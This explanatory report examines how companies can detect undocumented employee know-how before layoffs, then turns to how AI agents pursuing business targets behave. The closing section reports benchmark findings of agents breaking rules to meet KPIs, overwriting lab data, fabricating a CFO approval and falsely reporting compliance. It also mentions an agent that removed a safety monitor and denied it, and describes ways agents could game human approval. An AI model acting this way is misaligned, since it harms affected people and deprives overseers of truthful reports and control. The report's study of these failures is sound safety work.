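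Ferreira and colleagues also found a developer whom others considered essential, although 21 people had made more changes to the code. He seemed to matter because he got the community involved in discussions, which a count of code changes doesn't measure.

Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), estimated losses with methods banks use for financial risk. They counted a file as abandoned when people who had left were the last to change at least 90% of its lines. In a project at Avaya, a telecommunications company, departures left an average of 209 files abandoned each quarter. The estimated average for the worst 5% of quarters was 797, but this was extrapolated from only eight quarters of data.

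Researchers who studied Google's Chrome browser also simulated how much knowledge would have been lost if the same number of developers had left at random. The simulated losses were generally larger than the real ones, which suggests that people who had written a lot of the code were less likely to quit. A layoff can remove this protection. If a company selects people by salary, it may dismiss developers who would have stayed, so its past losses from turnover are a poor guide to the damage a layoff would do.

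The same data can help a company prepare for departures. Rigby and colleagues used records of who had worked on related files to suggest successors. Their suggestions were correct 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% for Chrome, and having successors reduced the estimated knowledge loss by up to 15%.

Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* (2017), repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects. Depending on the project, the average loss in the worst 5% of quarters was from about twice to more than 11 times the overall average. In seven of the projects, at least a quarter of the abandoned files were still abandoned two years later. Developers may have been afraid to change these files, or the files may have worked and needed no changes. Nassif and Robillard note that the method misses reviewers and others who know the code well but rarely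 change it, and they don't expect it to predict rare events reliably.

A single score for a whole project can also hide weak spots. *Revisiting Code Authorship in Large FLOSS Projects* (Pilone, Raglianti and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 large open-source projects using a similar measure, the smallest number of people who together wrote at least half of the code. Emacs, a text editor, scores 9 overall, but its Java port, most of its documentation and its build scripts each score 1. In 87% of the files across all 80 projects, a single person had written at least half of the lines.

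Pilone and colleagues followed up a study that Orrei and colleagues did in response to reports that technology bosses were threatening to base layoffs on developers' output. The earlier study found that some crucial developers contribute only to specific parts of a system, so an overall count can underrate them.

Some evidence suggests that losing all the key developers often does serious harm. *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022) cites a study of 1,932 open-source projects in which 16% had lost all their key engineers. Other developers continued the work in only 41% of those cases. Some of the rest may have failed for reasons other than lost knowledge, since people also leave projects that are already dying. A company can also assign someone to take over abandoned code, which a volunteer project can't do.

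The payments technician might hardly appear in such an analysis. She recovers a batch by typing commands into a live system, which may not change any files in Git. *Bus Factor In Practice* recommends adding messages and code reviews to the data. That would capture some of the help she gives her colleagues, but not a recovery that nobody has needed for over a year.

### What nobody has noticed

Managers can rate only the knowledge they are aware of, colleagues can name only the people they know they depend on, and software can count only what someone has recorded. For the technician, the results might look like this:

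| What the company would lose | Risk rating | Help network | Code authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her help with 80 tickets a month | Found if her manager knows about it | Found | Missed |
| Her ability to recover a batch | Found if her manager remembers the last failure | Found if the survey asks about it | Missed unless she wrote recovery software |
| Her habit of waiting for a report before a restart | Missed | Missed | Missed |

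Combining the methods helps with the first two rows but not the third. Like the makers of Fogbank, she doesn't know that this step matters, so nobody can learn it from her. A company can discover such a dependency only by seeing the work done without the person, for example during a trial absence, or by investigating why the process succeeds.

A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. If several colleagues say they would call the technician about a failed batch, the company has a good reason to find out what she knows before dismissing her. If nobody names her, the company may have asked the wrong question. A company that dismisses everyone below a certain score assumes that they have no knowledge because the survey didn't find any.

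### When a score can save a job

Employees who know that a score affects who keeps a job have a reason to influence the score. Under the IAEA's criteria, the technician's position rating is 5 partly because her knowledge is undocumented and nobody could readily replace her. If she writes down the recovery and teaches it to a colleague, the rating could fall to 3. In the Santander example, improving the documentation from 2 to 3 out of 5 moves her from just above the threshold to just below it. Under either score, she would have an incentive to keep the knowledge to herself. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, being hard to replace becomes the measured task, while teaching others goes unmeasured.

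Network measures give people a reason to seek contacts as well as to withhold knowledge. Two employees could agree to name each other in a survey, or someone could insist that every question go through them. Code authorship is easy to inflate too. Nassif and Robillard note that when a team migrates a project, Git can attribute every line to whoever carried out the move. A developer could get a similar result by reformatting old files. It is unclear how often employees would do any of this, but a company should expect more of it before a layoff than during a routine review.

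Managers can also game the scores. They may rate a friend's knowledge as critical, or rate critical knowledge as merely important when it belongs to someone they want gone. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that a company could adjust their protocol's settings to justify cuts it already wanted. They propose that someone approve, sign and date each change. This would leave evidence for an auditor, but it wouldn't stop a determined executive with the authority to approve the change.

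Protecting people who pass on what they know can reduce hoarding. The IAEA suggests including knowledge transfer in an employee's annual performance goals, but a bonus for meeting such a goal will do little to persuade someone who expects to be dismissed once a successor is ready. The payments company could instead guarantee the technician's job for two years after a colleague completes a recovery on a test system without her help. She would then gain security by teaching, and the company would know that the teaching had worked.

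The data are also sensitive. About 80% of Tennessee Valley Authority employees answered the voluntary survey about their retirement plans, and TVA says employees increasingly understood that it would not use their answers to make decisions about individuals. A company that used such answers to choose whom to lay off would get fewer honest answers the next time and could face age discrimination claims. Koeberg's register lists every employee's name, time to retirement and risk scores, so Eskom tells departments to control access to it.

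Message records can reveal even more, such as who has become isolated or who has started writing to a union representative. To limit this, a company can analyse only who contacts whom, delete the raw data afterwards and report results for whole departments. In a team of five, though, everyone will recognise an unnamed employee described as the one on whom the others depend.

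## Testing a cut before making it permanent

Before the payments company dismisses its senior technician, it can check how the team works without her. It can look at what happened while she was on holiday, or arrange a *trial absence*, a planned, reversible removal of a person from a task to see what fails. It can also have the team rehearse a failure without her. A company with many sites can make a cut at a few of them first.

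### What leave records show

Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, used leave records from BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile, to study what happened when a loan officer was away. Officers visited their clients' businesses and judged how much each client could repay, often from facts nobody had formally recorded. The data covered 480 officers and 187,000 clients from 2006 to 2008. Drexler and Schoar compared each client's borrowing and repayments while the officer was away with the same client's other months, and used clients whose officers were at work to account for changes that affected everyone.

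In an average month, a client had a 5.98% chance of getting a new loan and a 4.04% chance of missing a payment. The table shows the percentage-point change in each once the officer was gone.

| Why the officer was gone | Officers | New loan | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick leave | 32 | −1.19 | +0.95 |
| Maternity leave | 33 | −1.03 | +0.76 |
| Resignation | 15 | Little change | +1.16 |
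| Dismissal | 26 | −1.77 | +0.92 |

Sick leave comes closest to an unannounced test. It lasted about two months on average, and in that time the absent officer's clients were a fifth less likely to get a new loan. When officers resigned, lending to their clients hardly changed. These officers usually gave a few weeks' notice and wanted to keep a good reputation with other banks, so they had time and reason to brief their successors. The fall was largest after dismissals, but the dismissed officers seem to have made bad loans, so their replacements may have been right to turn some clients down.

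When loan officers were on sick leave, new loans fell less than half as much for clients with bigger loans, whom banks can usually assess more easily from records. This is consistent with a loss of unwritten knowledge. But fewer clients applied during the leave, perhaps because they preferred to wait for an officer they trusted. They might have waited even if the replacement had known everything the officer knew, because the replacement was a stranger to them.

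BancoEstado had dozens of absences to average, while the payments company has only one technician. Based on the earlier figures, the team would close about 148 tickets in a fortnight without her and 166 in a fortnight without one of her colleagues. If the counts vary only as much as independent random events do, a single comparison would rank the two absences wrongly about one time in seven. Comparing four fortnights of each would reduce that to about one time in 50. The company would get a clear result sooner by tracking the puzzling cases. About 37 come up in a fortnight, and if her colleagues can't solve them alone, nearly all would stay open while she was away.

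### Absences arranged as a test

An ordinary holiday can hide how much a team depends on someone, because colleagues prepare for the absence or phone that person. Some officers at BancoEstado prepared for maternity leave by lending more in the month before it.

Bank regulators have rules that prevent this, although they wrote them to catch fraud. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), banks should keep employees in jobs such as trading and wire transfers away from their work for at least two consecutive weeks, because most internal fraud requires the culprit's constant presence to conceal it. The bank must cut off the employee's remote access, stop colleagues from carrying out the employee's instructions and have someone else do the daily work. The absence must last until all pending transactions have cleared. The Reserve Bank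 of India's *Mandatory Leave for Employees Posted in Sensitive Positions or Areas of Operation* requires at least 10 consecutive working days of leave each year, without advance notice.

The payments company could follow the same rules to look for lost know-how. It would send each of the five team members away in turn for two or three weeks, at short notice, while the others did that person's work. Including everyone gives the company a comparison and avoids singling out the technician. The company would count tickets closed, tickets that customers reopened and puzzling cases still unsolved. It would also ask the team to write down each time someone wanted to call the absent person, and why. These notes may be more useful than the counts, since they identify the missing knowledge.

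The technician's absence should last until the others have to handle the cases they were saving for her return. A manager outside the team should be able to reach her in an emergency, and should record whatever prompted the call as something the team could not do alone.

A routine absence may bring some problems to light before it begins. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) found that loan officers reported more bad news about borrowers when they expected a colleague to take over. Reporting it themselves did less harm to their careers than having a successor uncover it.

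### Cutting one site at a time

An organization with many similar sites can make a cut in stages and use the untouched sites as a comparison. *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services* (Haines, Bowles and colleagues, 2017) tested removing weekend physiotherapy, social work and similar services from 12 wards in two Melbourne hospitals. Each month, each hospital withdrew the services from one more ward, in random order. The researchers then introduced a redesigned service in the same gradual way. *Decommissioning care* (Sheikh, 2017) called this the first published use of such a design.

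Before the trial began, hospital managers decided how much harm they would accept. The limit was an average of one extra day in hospital, or a rise of two percentage points in the share of patients who stayed longer than expected, came back unexpectedly within 28 days or had an adverse event such as a fall. The managers also agreed on rules for stopping the trial early and on exceptions for individual patients.

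The first trial was inconclusive. Patients without weekend services stayed an estimated 1.3 days longer (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.77), so the true increase could have been above or below the limit. When Haines and colleagues excluded the first month after each ward's cut, the estimate fell to 0.3 days (0.01 to 0.60), which was within the limit, but the other outcomes remained uncertain. In the second trial, patients without weekend services did no worse on any main measure than patients with the redesigned service.

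The difference may have arisen because staff needed time to adjust. A company that judges a cut by its first month may therefore mistake temporary disruption for lasting harm. It should decide beforehand how to treat that month. Haines and colleagues did not do this, and added the second calculation after reviewers had seen the study.

The trials provide little evidence about tacit knowledge, since the wards kept these services on weekdays. But another organization could copy the method. If the payments company had 12 regional teams, it could withdraw the senior technician from one team a month, in random order, and return the technician if the team's results fell below a limit agreed in advance.

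### Failures too rare for a trial

These comparisons work for tickets and hospital stays because both happen every day. Suppose the batch fails on average once in four years, half as often as in the earlier examples, and is equally likely to fail at any time. The chance of seeing no failure in a trial of t years is e^(−t/4). For a three-month trial, that is e^(−0.0625), or about 94%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, e^(−t/4) must be 0.05, so t = 4 × ln 20, or about 12 years.

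| Average time between failures | Chance of no failure in three months | Time needed at one site for a 95% chance of a failure | Sites needed for the same chance in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 88% | 6 years | 24 |
| 4 years | 94% | 12 years | 48 |

A quiet three-month trial is therefore almost no evidence that the technician's colleagues could recover a batch, because the company would probably have seen the same result if they couldn't.

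A company with 48 comparable sites could gather 12 years of experience in three months, and should expect about three failures in that time. If no site could recover without its expert, and each failure cost $400,000, the test would cost the company $1.2 million.

Pooling also works only if the result at one site helps to predict the result at another. That may be true of 48 branches with the same software and manual. But suppose 47 sites run a standard system that anyone with the manual can recover, while the technician looks after an old system with its own quirks. Three successful recoveries at standard sites would make the cut look safe everywhere. The chance of a failure at her site during the trial would still be only 6%, and the recoveries elsewhere would not show whether her site needs what she knows.

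### Rehearsing the failure

The company can stop a batch on purpose and see whether the other workers can recover it, instead of waiting for one to fail.

Google runs a yearly exercise of this kind, called Disaster Recovery Testing or DiRT, which lasts several days. According to *Weathering the Unexpected* in Communications of the ACM, the organizers break live systems and bar critical staff, experts and leaders from helping. In one drill, a simulated earthquake cut off the headquarters in Mountain View, California. A system for tracking approvals kept running elsewhere, but all the critical approvers were in Mountain View, and only they could change the list of approvers. In another, staff at a data centre had to buy diesel for its generators but didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-digit bill on his own credit card.

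Repeating a drill can reveal the next problem. When Google first tested its emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found the right call, and they discovered that the line could hold only 40.

DiRT takes up the time of hundreds of people and has caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Every test therefore needs a plan for undoing it, and a central team watches all the tests and steps in when something goes wrong. Teams can skip a test that they know a service would fail, which Google then counts as a failure, but they can't skip one because they expect the service to pass.

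The payments company could stop batches at different points on a test copy of its system and have the technician's colleagues recover them without her. It would compare their time and errors with hers on similar cases, and repeat the drill whenever the system changed. Even if they recovered all ten batches in a drill, they might still fail on up to 26% of similar batches, because at that failure rate they would have a 5% chance of ten successes in a row. Thirty successes in a row would lower this limit to about 10%.

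Even ten successes could affect the decision. At the earlier rate of one failure every two years, a limit of 26% would cut the expected loss from $50,000 a quarter to about $13,000, which is less than the $18,200 that dismissing her would save. This comparison leaves out her help with tickets.

The limit applies only to failures like the ones in the drill, and a drill can include only what its designers thought of. Krishnan, an organizer of Google's drills, said that Hurricane Sandy "corrected a lot of our assumptions", according to Network Computing. Stopping batches at random points would produce some cases nobody had listed, but the test copy would still leave out the bank's software, which is why the technician waits before a restart. The company could include the bank by interrupting a small live batch that pays only the company's own accounts. If some payments then went out twice, the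 team would learn that the wait matters.

### Damage after the trial ends

A trial can also go well because it ends too soon. In 2001, the US Navy began testing smaller crews under a programme called optimal manning. *Impact of Manning and Infrastructure Initiatives on the Surface Navy* (Rodney, Bowes and colleagues, 2009) reports that the destroyer USS Milius performed satisfactorily with 235 enlisted sailors from June 2001 to October 2002, when similar ships had about 300. The Navy then cut crews on several classes of ship.

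Sailors whose posts had been cut stayed aboard until their tours ended, so the cuts did not take full effect until 2008. Rodney and colleagues found that maintenance backlogs and reports of equipment failures were rising by then, although one of the Navy's main sets of readiness data showed no decline. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) found no clear trend in ship inspection results either. But inspectors examined only 9 to 17 cruisers and destroyers a year, and crews told GAO that people from other ships and from shore had helped them prepare.

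In 2010, the Navy concluded that optimal manning had harmed readiness and began to restore its crews. According to GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017), higher maintenance costs had offset the savings on personnel. It is unclear how much of the increase was due to smaller crews, since the Navy had also reduced training and shore maintenance, and deployments had become longer. Lost know-how may have contributed. Leaders on the 11 ships GAO visited said that new sailors needed more training on the job, and that smaller crews had fewer people to give it.

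Even if a cut takes full effect at once, the damage can take years to appear, as it did with the phones that failed during four years of use. A company can keep measuring after a trial ends, but by then it may have made the same cut everywhere and have nothing left to compare the results with.

Colleagues may also cope for a while by remembering the technician's advice. Suppose they remember enough to solve 60 of the 80 puzzling cases in the first month, and that this number falls by a tenth each month as the system changes and they forget. They would solve an average of 54 cases a month during a three-month trial, but a year after she left they would solve only about 17 a month. The company should therefore check whether results get worse during the trial. It could also give some of the cases to a new employee who has never worked with her.

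Other knowledge becomes useful only after conditions change. The Navy's trials measured work at sea because planners had long assumed that crews were busier there than in port. Crews later told GAO that their work in port was growing because ships needed more guards and shore workshops did less maintenance. The trials could not have tested whether a smaller crew would cope with work that came later. Similarly, a successful payments trial this spring shows little about how the team would recover a batch after the bank replaces its software.

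### What a company can find, limit or miss

With these methods, the company can find some losses before a cut and put an upper limit on others, but it can't learn anything reliable about the rest.

| Possible loss | Best test | What the company can know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Help with everyday cases | Trial absence of a few weeks | Roughly how large the loss is |
| Contacts or permissions that only one person has | Trial absence or drill | What is missing |
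| Recovery from a rare failure that someone can simulate | Repeated drills | An upper limit on the loss |
| Gradual decline in routine work | Staged cut with comparison sites | An upper limit for the length of the trial |
| Recovery from a failure nobody has imagined | None | Nothing reliable |
| Knowledge needed only after an unforeseen change | None | Nothing reliable |

If the company finds a loss, it can repair the loss before the technician leaves or decide to keep her. If it has an upper limit on the loss, it can compare that limit with the saving. It can do neither for the cases in the last two rows, but it can make the cut easier to undo.

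Suppose the company can keep the technician available for a retainer of $500 a week, or $26,000 a year, and calling her back would reduce the cost of an unforeseen failure from $400,000 to $50,000. The retainer would pay for itself if such failures happened more than about once every 13 years. The company can't measure that rate, but it would need a lot of confidence in its software, bank and remaining staff to expect to go 13 years without one.

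The option to call someone back loses value over time. CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, reviewed several schemes for returning sailors from shore posts to ships. The arrangement suited cryptologists, who did the same kind of work ashore as at sea. In other jobs, critics feared that ships would refuse replacements whose skills had faded. Keeping extra people ashore was also expensive.

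The payments company could avoid both problems by moving the technician to a useful job that still involves the payments system. It could wait to abolish her old post until the team had handled a major change to the bank's software without her.

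## Writing objectives for AI agents that run business operations

A manager who has tested a cut can decide against it, even if that means missing a target, but an AI agent with the same target might make the cut anyway. Researchers have begun to measure what agents do when a business target conflicts with something else the company wants, and their results affect how a company should word an objective.

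### What agents do to reach a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 simulated jobs in which an agent's key performance indicator (KPI), the number that measures its success, conflicts with the rules of its role. Each job gives the agent a computer and a task of several steps. For example, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial needs 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 in its database qualify. The other 25 have a lab result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10. Without evidence, one model treated these results as probable data entry errors, overwrote all 25 and met the quota.

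Each job has one version in which the user orders the agent to reach the number and another in which the user only mentions that a good number matters. Four AI models judged the records of each run, and Li and colleagues counted a violation when the median judgement was that the agent had intentionally broken a rule. They first published the benchmark in December 2025. A later version covers 12 models with up to 80 runs each, and violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%. The table shows four of the models.

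| Model | All runs | User only mentions the number | User orders the agent to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Softer wording did not reliably reduce rule-breaking. GPT-5.5 broke rules slightly more often without an order, but only by three runs out of 40. When Li and colleagues later asked models to judge their own runs, the models often labelled their actions unethical.

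The researchers deliberately left loopholes in the simulated systems, so these rates don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real companies. Nearly half of the jobs are in healthcare, and only four concern corporate, personnel or legal work. Most of the models now have successors, but newer models are not necessarily safer. When Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors, violations were more common in four of the newer models and less common in five.

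In those jobs the agent's instructions contained the rules. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, put the rules where an employee would find them. They created seven fictional organizations with staff directories, internal documents and chat, and 97 tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule, such as paying a claim on hold for a fraud review. In one version of each task, the user states the rule. In another, the rule appears only in an internal document that the task mentions. The researchers ran each version with and without pressure to finish. Under pressure, the agent had instructions not to leave the work unfinished, and the software running it sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. These are the average violation rates of 12 open models:

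| Where the agent could find the rule | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The averages don't show how much the models differed. Under pressure, the violation rate for rules in documents was 1.0% for one model and 89.7% for another. In 98.3% of these violations, the agent had been shown the rule's text before it first used a work tool. In a sample examined more closely, agents usually gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule.

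In 60 of 178 violations that occurred only under pressure, the agent also claimed in its final report that it had complied. One agent recorded an approval that the chief financial officer had never given, then submitted a regulatory return that still needed the officer's signature.

Lee and colleagues used only one program to run the agents and tested no proprietary models, so putting a rule in the instruction instead of the manual may make less difference in other setups. Still, moving the rule takes a company almost no work, and agents under pressure committed about 80% fewer violations when it was in the instruction.

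### Harm that no rule mentions

The payments company has no rule that someone must be able to recover a failed batch, so an agent would break no rule by dismissing the senior technician. It could score perfectly on both benchmarks and still dismiss her, because they test whether an agent obeys rules it can read. One version of Unfinished-Bench has no rule, but there the circumstances permit the action, and the researchers use that version only to detect agents that are too cautious. Lee and colleagues mention PhantomPolicy, a benchmark that hides policy information from the agent. It comes closer to this case, but the harm it tests for is still the violation of an existing policy.

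Some older experiments do test for harm that an agent's objective doesn't mention. In a 2018 paper cited by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compared ways to limit side effects in simple grid games. In one game of this kind, the agent scores points for reaching a goal, but a box stands in its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner where nobody can get it out. A score that the agent never sees counts this as damage. The agent can see the box, but an agent running a business may have no record of the know-how it could destroy.

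Researchers could build a more realistic test by giving an agent a support team's tickets, messages and payroll, along with a cost target, and saying nothing about rare failures. After the agent had made its cuts, they would simulate a failure and check whether the remaining staff could handle it. Half of the simulated teams should have a senior employee whose skills are common, so that an agent couldn't pass by protecting everyone with a high salary.

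### A cut of 20%

Suppose the payments company tells its business agent to "cut support costs by 20%", and the agent can save money only by removing people from the team. The team's weekly pay is $6,600, so the agent has to save $1,320 a week.

| Who leaves | Weekly saving | Share of pay | Tickets closed per month | Can the team recover a batch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technician | $1,800 | 27% | 320 | No |
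| One colleague | $1,200 | 18% | 360 | Yes |
| Two colleagues | $2,400 | 36% | 260 | Yes |

The technician is the only person whose dismissal would meet the 20% target by itself. Dismissing two colleagues would also meet it, but the team would close fewer tickets than if it lost only her. An agent that maximizes closed tickets would therefore dismiss her, even if it correctly counted all the help she gives. With a target of 18%, the same agent would dismiss one colleague instead. Whoever chose 20% probably didn't consider this difference.

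The company could avoid this result by asking for savings of "up to 20%", but it would still need a way to make the agent take the recovery into account.

### Adding a score or a price

One option is to add a knowledge score to the objective, so that the agent loses points when know-how disappears. The company has to assess what its staff know and decide how much weight to give the score. Employees and managers can game such scores, and an agent can do it much faster. If the score depends on how many tasks have written instructions, the team's existing recovery document would earn full marks. The agent can also turn old tickets into a manual for every task in an afternoon, then dismiss the people who did the work.

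A price in dollars is harder to satisfy with paperwork, because it depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose that dismissing the technician saves $120,000 a year once payroll taxes and benefits are included, and that a batch fails 0.25 times a year on average, as in the example of slow trials. Leave her tickets aside. If her absence adds D dollars to the cost of each failure, dismissing her saves money when

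0.25 × D < 120,000

The two sides are equal when D is $480,000. In the earlier examples D is $400,000, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year and the company would save a net $20,000 a year by dismissing her.

This calculation assumes that the company never tries to replace her skill. Suppose instead that after the first failure it hires a successor at the same cost, who needs two years to learn the recovery. The company saves $120,000 a year for an average of four years before that failure, or $480,000. It then loses D, plus an expected 0.5 × D from further failures while the successor learns, so its total expected loss is 1.5 × D. The break-even value of D falls to $320,000. If each failure costs $400,000, the expected loss is $600,000, which is $120,000 more than the company saves by dismissing her now. Spread over the four years, the $600,000 comes to $150,000 a year, which the agent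 should compare with her salary.

| Average time between failures | Break-even cost per failure, no rebuilding | Break-even cost per failure, two years of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $240,000 | $120,000 |
| 4 years | $480,000 | $320,000 |
| 10 years | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 |

The failure rate is the least certain of these figures. If the company has seen two failures in eight years, its best estimate is 0.25 failures a year, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.90. Without rebuilding, the break-even cost could then be from about $130,000 to $4 million.

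A company that cares only about expected cost can use the average of the rates it considers plausible, and high rates raise this average more than low ones reduce it. If 0.03, 0.25 and 0.90 were equally likely, the average would be 0.39 and the break-even cost would drop from $480,000 to about $305,000. An agent that picks its own rate from this range can justify either decision, so someone with no stake in the savings should set the rate, and the agent should not be able to change it.

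### Limiting what the agent may do

A company can also forbid certain actions regardless of how much they would save. For example, it might let the agent eliminate at most one job a quarter, and only after a trial absence. Marklund and colleagues argue that fixed objectives become more dangerous as agents become more capable, but their argument concerns objectives that score only outcomes. A limit on actions is different because the agent may not break it even to get a good result. The company also doesn't need to estimate a failure rate. However, the limit blocks or delays useful cuts along with harmful ones.

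An agent that is forbidden to dismiss the technician could still transfer her to another team, cancel her overtime or give her night shifts until she resigned. It could also leave her post empty when she retired. The limit should therefore cover anything that takes a person away from their work for longer than a trial absence.

The company should enforce the limit through the agent's permissions as well as its instructions. In the violations that Lee and colleagues examined closely, agents most often used an emergency option that the work tool offered, even though the situation did not meet the conditions for using it. If the agent's payroll account can't end a contract or change a shift, the agent has no such option to misuse.

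Another approach is to penalize side effects, so that the agent loses points for changing anything except costs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the ideal case, in which the agent leaves every attribute omitted from the proxy unchanged. They prove in Proposition 2 that if the proxy also values the attributes it includes correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value.

In the earlier example, the company valued measured output m and tacit capability k as m + 2k, resources limited m² + k² to 100, and both m and k started at 5. If the agent has to hold k at 5, it can raise m only to 8.66, by using up idle resources. The company's value then rises from 15 to 18.66, whereas it fell to 10 under the unrestricted agent. The restriction also keeps the company from reaching the best possible value of 22.36, which requires more k than it had at the start.

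To apply this, a company needs a way to measure change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare how the world would probably look with and without the agent, and to penalize large differences. If the payments company compares only its staff records, losing the technician counts the same as losing any colleague. The agent could replace her with a cheaper contractor with the same job title, and the records would hardly change. If the company tries to compare everything, the penalty also applies to changes the company wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect such limits to remain hard to implement reliably, because the list of things an agent should leave alone is long and largely unknown.

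### Revising the objective

The company could review the results at regular intervals and revise the agent's objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision alone guarantees nothing. An agent might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score before the first review, so in the worst case the principal does best to switch the agent off immediately (Proposition 3). They therefore assume an efficient agent, which gives up an omitted attribute only as far as its score requires, to show when revision works.

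The principal then has to choose which attributes to include in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the extra value from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources this uses:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

U is the principal's true utility and C is the cost function that limits resources. In the payments example, the sensitivity of m is 1/(2m) and that of k is 2/(2k).

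| State of the company | Sensitivity of output m | Sensitivity of capability k | What the agent should pursue next |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 5, k = 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Capability |
| m = 8.66, k = 5 | 0.06 | 0.20 | Capability |
| m = 4.47, k = 8.94 | 0.11 | 0.11 | Nothing, since this is the best state |

According to Theorem 3, if the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, an efficient agent that raises the proxy also raises true utility, as long as it stays close enough to the starting point. If the agent changes the world at a rate below ε and the principal reviews it every δ units of time, the agent moves less than ε × δ between reviews. When that distance is short enough for Theorem 3 to apply, true utility rises in every interval (Proposition 4). If the principal also holds the other attributes constant and lets the agent trade only the most sensitive attribute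 against the least sensitive one, the principal eventually reaches the best state (Proposition 5). These results assume, among other things, that the principal's utility has no increasing returns.

They also assume that the principal sees the whole state of the world before each revision, which tacit capability prevents. The payments company sees m on its dashboard but not k. In the original example, k falls from 5 to 2.68 while m rises from 8.66 to 9.63. A manager who could see both would have changed the target before this began, because the same resources would already have done over three times as much good if spent on capability. A manager who sees only m would conclude that the objective was working and renew it. More frequent reviews would not help, because the dashboard shows nothing wrong until a batch fails.

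The limit on speed is also hard to apply, because staffing changes come in large steps. Dismissing the only person who can recover a batch takes the company from full capability to almost none in a day. The agent could instead reduce her schedule from five days a week to four, then three, with a review after each step.

A company can make part of k visible by having the team rehearse a recovery without her before each review. Each rehearsal takes staff time, and waiting for the results delays the savings. The agent could also make the results misleading by coaching the team on the cases in the rehearsal, or by delaying its riskiest cuts until the week after a review. The reviewer should get the results from the people who ran the rehearsal rather than from the agent, because agents in Unfinished-Bench often reported following rules they had broken.

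### Asking a person to approve each cut

The company could let the agent propose dismissals and have a manager approve or reject them, since the manager may know things the agent doesn't. A manager who was there during the last failed batch would probably refuse to let the technician go. Reviewing the proposals takes little time for a team of five, but a manager who receives 300 a month will start approving them without much thought.

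The approver may also know less than the agent. If the proposal shows only that the cost per ticket will fall from $62 to $52, a manager at headquarters has no reason to object. An agent seeking approval can choose which figures to show, send the request to whoever approves most readily, or split a large cut into small ones that each look harmless. It could also claim an approval that nobody gave, as the agent with the regulatory return did, so approvals should be recorded in a system the agent can't write to.

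Approval works better when the manager has to find something out. The form could require the manager to say who else has recovered a batch without the technician's help, and when. If the manager can't name anyone, they learn what the company would lose before they agree to the cut.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft ask of their models

Developers also give their models general rules, which apply even when a company's instruction is poor. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. A model should grasp what people want instead of following their instructions word for word, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that minimizing harm includes accounting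 for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

OpenAI also limits how far a model may interpret what people want. It warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should instead raise consequences the user may have overlooked and let the user decide. If the manager asks it to cut support costs by 20%, it should point out that dismissing the technician would leave nobody who can recover a batch. If the manager still wants to dismiss her, the Spec gives the model little reason to refuse.

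The manager could also tell the model not to worry about side effects. The previous version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) listed controlling side effects as a way to reduce the damage from a model's mistakes. Mowshowitz reports that the new version changes this from a root-level principle to a user-level one, which a user can explicitly override. He regrets the change, although an AI model he consulted predicted it would make no practical difference. However, the Spec prohibits models from getting around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent that may not dismiss the technician would also be barred from pushing her to resign.

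Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), the draft centres on human control and is meant to guide development from 2027. It also bans certain actions (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Bans do little to protect the technician unless one covers staffing cuts, because an agent that dismisses her breaks no other rule.

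Neither document is evidence of how models behave. Microsoft wrote its draft for future models, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the revision, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### The case for fewer protections

All of these safeguards can preserve waste. If the agent must prove that nobody will ever need what a departing employee knows, it can never propose a departure, because no test can rule out a failure that nobody has imagined. In the example with m and k, a company that forbids all changes stays at a value of 15, although it could reach 18.66 just by using its idle resources.

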